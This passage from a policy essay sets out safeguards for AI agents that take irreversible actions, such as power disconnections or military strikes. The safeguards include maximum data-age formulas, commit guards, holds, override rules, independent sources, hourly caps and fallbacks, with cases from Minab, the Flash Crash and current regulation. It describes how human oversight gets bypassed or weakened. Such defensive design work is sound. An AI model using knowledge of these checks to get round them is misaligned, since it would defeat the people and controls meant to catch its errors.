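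| Irreversible | Death, injury or a loss that nobody can restore | Cutting a building's power | All of these, plus an independent source, a person's approval and a working fallback |

The grade has to reflect what could happen if the records are wrong. According to the register, plot 2207 is an empty warehouse, so cutting its power looks harmless. An agent that based its grades on the register would skip the checks that could expose the register's mistake. The company should therefore treat every disconnection as irreversible, and lower the grade for a building only after somebody has recently confirmed what is inside.

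A harmless step can also become dangerous when its output takes effect without review. Drafting a disconnection list is low-risk if an engineer has to approve it, but if a second program sends the list straight to the switches, the drafting step needs the same checks as an irreversible action.

In the next table, an asterisk marks a rule or rating that rests on reasoning alone, without a direct test.

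| Check | Where it runs | What happens on failure | Who may override | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | When data arrives | Quarantine the batch and use the last good copy | A data engineer, one batch at a time* | Moderate: wide use, but no count of the harm prevented | Staff time spent on false alarms |
| Provenance back to the oldest observation | Whenever a program copies or summarises data | Treat the data as too old* | Nobody* | Limited: small tests on invented cases | Changes to every program in the chain |
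| Maximum data age | When the agent proposes an action | Hold the action until somebody observes the fact again* | A named manager, one action at a time* | Moderate: far fewer wrong decisions in one simulation | A call or visit, usually about a record that is still right |
| Commit guard | When the action takes effect | Block it and return the current facts | Nobody* | Strong, but only for the conditions it tests | Under a millisecond in a database, plus the work of writing conditions |
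| Hourly cap | At the switch or other final control* | Queue the remaining actions | A duty manager, for a fixed number of extra actions* | Moderate: post-mortems and arithmetic | Slower response in an emergency |
| Independent source | Before an irreversible action | Hold the action until a person settles the disagreement* | A named manager, one action at a time* | Limited: accident reports, but no trials with working agents | High where no second source exists |
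| Human approval | Before an irreversible action | Cancel the action | Nobody* | Mixed: reviewers often accept wrong advice | Reviewers' time |
| Working fallback | When a check or a feed fails | Alert a person* | Nobody* | Moderate: long use in medical devices | Upkeep and regular tests |

Drift alarms and staged rollout are useful alongside these checks because they find faults in whole datasets and shared files, but they cannot show that a particular building is safe to disconnect.

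### Setting a maximum age

If facts of some kind change at a constant rate λ, the chance that a record of age τ is false is 1 − e^(−λτ). To keep that chance at or below a tolerated error ε, set the two equal and solve for τ:

maximum age = −ln(1 − ε)/λ.

If the rate λ is 2 per cent a year and the tolerated error ε is one in 1,000, this is 0.0010005/0.02, or about 0.05 years (18 days). When ε is small, ε/λ gives almost the same answer.

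| Fact | Assumed rate of change | Maximum age for 1 error in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of an average building | 2% a year | 6 months | 18 days | 44 hours |
| Use of a building in the harbour district | 11% a year | 33 days | 3.3 days | 8 hours |
| Ticket price | Once every 10 minutes | 6 seconds | 0.6 seconds | 0.06 seconds |

An agent that reasons for ten seconds can't meet any of the limits for a ticket price, so it needs a commit guard.

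The more harm a mistake would do, the smaller the acceptable chance of error. If acting on a false record does L times as much harm as acting on a true one does good, acting is worthwhile only when the chance that the record is false is below 1/(L + 1). A limit of one in 1,000 therefore suits decisions where a mistake does about 1,000 times as much harm as a correct action does good.

How old the data can be also depends on how many decisions a company makes. At a limit of one error in 1,000, a company that makes 10 decisions a day accepts up to about four errors a year, while one that makes 1,000 a day accepts up to 365. To stay within four errors a year, the second company can tolerate only one error in 100,000, which reduces the maximum age of its data from 18 days to a little over four hours.

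The company only has to confirm the buildings it is about to disconnect. If there are 30 on the list and each phone call takes five minutes, one person can do it in two and a half hours. Keeping a whole register within an 18-day limit is unrealistic, since 100,000 buildings would need about 5,500 visits a day.

No maximum age can catch an entry that was wrong from the start, such as a surveyor's typing error.

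When nobody knows the rate of change, the company can estimate a cautious upper bound for it. Suppose its staff revisit 150 randomly chosen buildings whose records are a year old and find no changes. If the true rate were λ, the chance of finding none would be e^(−150λ), which falls to 5 per cent when λ is about 3/150, or 2 per cent a year. That rate again gives an age limit of 18 days. If staff made only 30 visits and found no changes, the cautious rate would be 10 per cent a year and the age limit less than four days. Without any visits, no record is recent enough, so every irreversible action needs a new observation.

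Rates of change can also increase suddenly. After a flood or the start of a war, schools can become shelters and offices can become clinics within days. An organisation should then treat observations from before the event as expired, even if they are still valid under the formula.

### Warn or block

A warning causes little disruption and leaves the decision to a person, who may have information that the software lacks. But the person can ignore it, as commanders reportedly did before the Minab strike. A block is harder to ignore, but 999 in 1,000 records that have just passed the 18-day limit are still correct, so no company would long tolerate software that simply blocked their use.

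For costly and irreversible actions, a temporary hold avoids both problems. The software stops the action and shows which fact needs confirming and whom to call. It releases the action once somebody enters a new observation. Confirming the fact should be quicker than filling in the override form, since people in a hurry will choose the faster option. For a minor action, a note in the log is enough.

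Some proposals depend on the system detecting when it is uncertain. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents stop and call a person in uncertain situations. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes a bill by US Senator Kirsten Gillibrand that would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person. Neither measure would have helped the clinic, because its entry looked normal. The age of the data is a better trigger, since software can measure it without relying on the agent's confidence.

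### Who may override a hold

The hold ends if someone phones the building and confirms that it is still a warehouse. An override is needed only to act without that confirmation. Restricting overrides to senior staff may not be enough of a safeguard, since senior commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings at Minab.

Making overrides hard to use in bulk would probably help more. Each override should cover a single action and expire within an hour or so. The person who signs it should not be the one whose work the hold is delaying.

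Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would make one commander accountable "for each engagement or class of engagements", however much AI contributed. This would establish who is responsible for a strike, but if all strikes on naval buildings counted as one class, a commander could be accountable for a thousand targets without having examined any of them individually.

The record of an override should show which check failed, how old the data was, who signed and why the action couldn't wait. Somebody should later add whether the data turned out to be correct. The agent should have no write access to the override log, a separation the Australian Signals Directorate also recommends.

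An organisation that tracks the outcomes of overrides can learn whether its limits are too strict. If 200 overridden records are all correct, the error rate among such records is probably below 3/200, or 1.5 per cent. An organisation would need about 3,000 correct records in a row to support a rate below one in 1,000, so a few months of harmless overrides are weak grounds for abolishing a limit.

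Human approval also needs testing. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) introduced a framework from the regulator IMDA in January. The framework recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and regular audits of whether that oversight still works. The electricity company could run such an audit by mixing 20 test proposals, each listing a known clinic as a warehouse, into a month's real ones, with a safeguard that keeps the test proposals from reaching the switches. If the engineers approve 12 of the 20, they are catching fewer than half of these errors.

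### When a second source must agree

Checking a second source can reveal errors that an age limit can't, including those that were in a record from the start. Suppose a seven-year-old register entry says "warehouse" and has a 13 per cent chance of being false. The billing department's records, which it collected itself, wrongly show a warehouse for 5 per cent of the buildings that have changed and something else for 5 per cent of those that haven't.

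| | Share of buildings | Chance that the register is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records also say "warehouse" | 83% | 0.8% |
| Billing records say something else | 17% | 74% |

Engineers who investigate the disagreements will find a real error about 75 per cent of the time. If every record that is seven years old set off an alarm, only 13 per cent of the alarms would lead to a real error, so engineers would have much more reason to take the disagreements seriously.

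The benefit shrinks quickly if the sources aren't fully independent. If billing clerks had copied a fifth of their entries from the register, the risk that remains when the billing records and the register agree would rise from 0.8 to 3.6 per cent. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests confirming the critical parts of an agent's output against multiple sources and having redundant agents check one another, but two agents that read the same register still provide only one source about the building.

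Even 0.8 per cent is eight times a tolerated error of one in 1,000, so for irreversible actions a second source has to be up to date as well as independent. Somebody has to call the building or look at a current picture of it. The company can drop this requirement if an engineer visited the building yesterday and identified it correctly, because that visit already provided an up-to-date check.

### Minimum waits and hourly caps

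A compulsory wait makes sense when the fact changes slowly, delay does little harm and someone can use the time to catch a mistake. For example, the company could text the account holder an hour before cutting off the power and ask whether anything in the building depends on electricity. The clinic's staff would then have a chance to correct the mistake. A commit guard should still recheck the facts when the hour is over.

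A cap on actions per hour limits the damage from errors that every other check has missed. If an agent takes r actions an hour, a share q of them is wrong and detection takes D hours, it takes about r × q × D wrong actions before someone stops it. To keep that number at or below H, the cap has to satisfy

r ≤ H/(q × D).

A fault in a shared table can make every action wrong, so a cautious company sets q to 1. If it is prepared to risk 10 wrong disconnections and detection takes two hours, it can allow five disconnections an hour. If a better alarm cuts detection time to 15 minutes, it can allow 40. A company that wants its agents to act faster would first have to detect their mistakes sooner.

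The cap should be enforced at the switches rather than on each agent, because ten agents limited to five buildings an hour each could still cut off 50 buildings an hour. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends rate limits, mainly to interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt attackers.

The cap should also be a fixed number. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The official report by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) describes a program that sold stock-index futures at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. As other traders bought and sold more, the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

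Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 2012 when faulty software sent over four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The SEC found that the firm lacked adequate limits and that nobody had acted on 97 automated emails sent to staff before the market opened, which pointed to an error. A cap set in advance would have limited the losses without anyone having to act on the emails.

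A natural cap on military strikes is the number of targets that people have recently checked. Just Security cites a sworn statement by the Pentagon's AI chief that the military fired more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets in four days of fighting in Iran. If each check took half an hour, checking every target would take 1,000 hours, or 32 people working eight-hour shifts for four days. That seems a small staff for a campaign of that size, though the estimate assumes that current images and other sources were available for every target.

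### When stopping is the more dangerous choice

Acting on a doubtful record is the better choice when a delay would do more harm than a wrong decision. For example, if demand for electricity exceeds supply and nobody reduces the load within minutes, the whole grid may fail, and the clinic will lose power along with everyone else.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, exempts certain operator-supervised defences against "time-critical or saturation attacks" from a review by senior officials. That is reasonable for a system that has to stop an incoming missile, because the attacker sets the deadline. Urgency would be a poor reason to skip the checks on a building, since it will stay in place while they are done.

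Preparation can make emergencies less dangerous. The electricity company can keep a list of recently verified buildings to disconnect first. If those aren't enough, it can cut power to each district in turn for half an hour. The clinic's refrigerators keep vaccines cold for four hours without power, so its stock would survive even though the register was wrong. A half-hour cut could still kill a patient whose ventilator has a ten-minute battery, so the company needs a separately verified list of homes with such equipment.

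Another objection is that frequent false blocks teach people to override. The remedy is to treat a high override rate as a fault in the check. As a starting point, if staff override more than one hold in ten, engineers should have to improve the rule or find a better source before anyone disciplines the staff. The planted clinics would show whether reviewers were still paying attention.

Others would require machines only to be as accurate as humans. Just Security describes a bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin that would permit some autonomous weapons under a waiver if their error rate was no higher than that of trained people. Equal error rates are a sensible minimum, but a system that makes far more decisions will still make more mistakes.

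Automated systems can also cause harm when many of them stop at the same time, as in the Flash Crash. When prices fell sharply, some firms' trading systems shut down automatically. Their traders then had to work out, among other things, whether the price moves "could be an artifact of erroneous data", according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Stopping was a sensible precaution for each firm, but with so many buyers gone, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices more than 60 per cent away from their levels minutes earlier. The exchanges later cancelled those trades, but let many others at badly depressed prices stand.

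The price moves were real, but it was reasonable to suspect bad data. According to ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010), the New York Stock Exchange's quotes for 1,665 securities arrived 5 to 20 or more seconds late for more than five minutes. A strict freshness check would have rejected many of those quotes and might have driven even more buyers out of the market.

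A different kind of pause seems to have helped. At 2:45:28 pm, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically stopped trading in the main stock-index future for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed, though the timing doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery. Unlike the firms' shutdowns, the pause stopped buyers and sellers together, so nobody could sell into a market that had lost its buyers. Regulators then introduced circuit breakers that work the same way. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes a five-minute halt across all US markets in any stock whose price moves 10 per cent within five minutes.

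Agents that share a source could fail together, as the trading firms did. Suppose 40 electricity companies use the same land register, and all of them refuse to disconnect anyone when the register fails a freshness check. If this happened during a power shortage, grid operators could not cut demand by disconnecting customers. Regulators could reduce this risk by finding out how many companies depend on each source and rehearsing the loss of widely shared ones.

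An agent that runs something essential needs a way to carry on when its data fails. Some automated insulin pumps adjust the dose every few minutes using readings from a glucose sensor. If the readings stop, the pump goes back to a dose that the patient and doctor chose in advance. Stopping insulin completely would be dangerous, because a person with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill within hours without it. Continuing to adjust the dose from the last reading could be worse, since too much insulin can quickly cause a dangerous drop in blood sugar.

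The preset dose isn't as good as one based on current readings, but it is safe enough for most people for a while. It can also go out of date, since a dose chosen for a child two years ago may now be wrong. An organisation therefore has to set a maximum age for its fallback data too, and run the fallback regularly to check that it still works.

### What existing rules require

Several laws and official documents already require parts of this scheme. None of the four in force sets a limit on data age.

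| Rule | Who has to follow it | Closest requirement | Limit on data age |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Providers and users of high-risk AI, except for military purposes | Suitable data, automatic logs and resilience to errors | None |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | The US military, for weapon systems | Monitoring of data inputs, and a stop if the system can't stay within its intended time and area | None |
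| SEC market access rule (2010) | Brokers with direct access to US markets | Automatic rejection of orders that exceed set limits or look erroneous | None |
| Six-agency guidance on agents (2026) | Nobody, since it is advice | Grading of actions, human approval, several sources and rate limits | None |
| US Senate's draft defence bill (2026) | The US military, if it becomes law | Records of target selection data, and a repository of incidents | None that published analyses mention |

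Under the EU AI Act, the data used to develop a high-risk system must be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Organisations that use such a system must also ensure that the input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. The land register could meet that standard as a whole and still contain the clinic's entry. The Act also requires automatic logs, which these organisations must keep for at least six months, but the logs don't have to record when somebody last observed each fact.

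These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including safety components in electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Lawyers could disagree about whether a disconnection program is a safety component.

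The SEC rule comes closest to a compulsory block. A broker's system must test orders before they reach the market and reject any that exceed preset credit limits or appear to be mistakes in price or size. The broker must keep direct control of these tests, so a customer in a hurry can't switch them off. Its chief executive must also certify them every year. But the rule covers only the order itself, so an order of normal size at a normal price passes even if the trader based it on last year's accounts.

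The Department of Defense directive requires a weapon system to end an engagement, or get input from its operator, if it can't stay within the time and area its commanders intended. Before the military starts using certain autonomous weapons, officials must verify that someone will monitor changes in "data inputs" that could contribute to failures. The deputy defence secretary can waive the whole review if there is an urgent military need, and the waiver clause doesn't require a record of the reasons.

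The directive's scope is a larger gap. It applies only to weapon systems, which appears to leave out software that just helps staff plan strikes, as Maven did at Minab. The directive also aims to prevent "unintended engagements", roughly meaning force against people or objects that commanders didn't intend to hit. The commanders intended to hit the building in Minab but were wrong about what it was, so it is debatable whether the term covers their mistake.

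A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026). The directive's 2023 text, however, sets no maximum age for the intelligence used to select a target. The memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, and the senator has warned against cutting testing time or existing safeguards. These positions conflict only over barriers that catch errors, so publishing how many errors each barrier catches would help.

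A bill in the House of Representatives would extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, one analyst called this a "big change." Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the more detailed Senate version would require ways to intervene, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. Such records could show investigators how old a label was, but only after the strike.

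Just Security finds that the proposals don't address the pace and scale of operations, and barely cover AI's role in developing targets before the final decision to strike. The school's outdated label entered the process at that earlier stage. A commander who reviews only the finished strike proposal sees a military site with precise coordinates and has no obvious reason to object.

A law could require each organisation to state, for every type of fact behind an irreversible action, how fast that fact changes, what chance of error the organisation accepts, and the maximum data age that follows from those two figures. Inspectors could then test the stated rate of change on a random sample of those facts. The law can't set one maximum age for all data, because a ticket price changes much faster than a building's use.

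Medicine has a precedent for strict limits on the age of data. US federal rules for blood banks require laboratories to test a blood sample less than three days old before a transfusion if the patient has been pregnant or had a transfusion in the past three months. These patients may have recently formed antibodies that an older sample wouldn't show. The three-day limit doesn't apply to other patients, whose blood is less likely to have changed.
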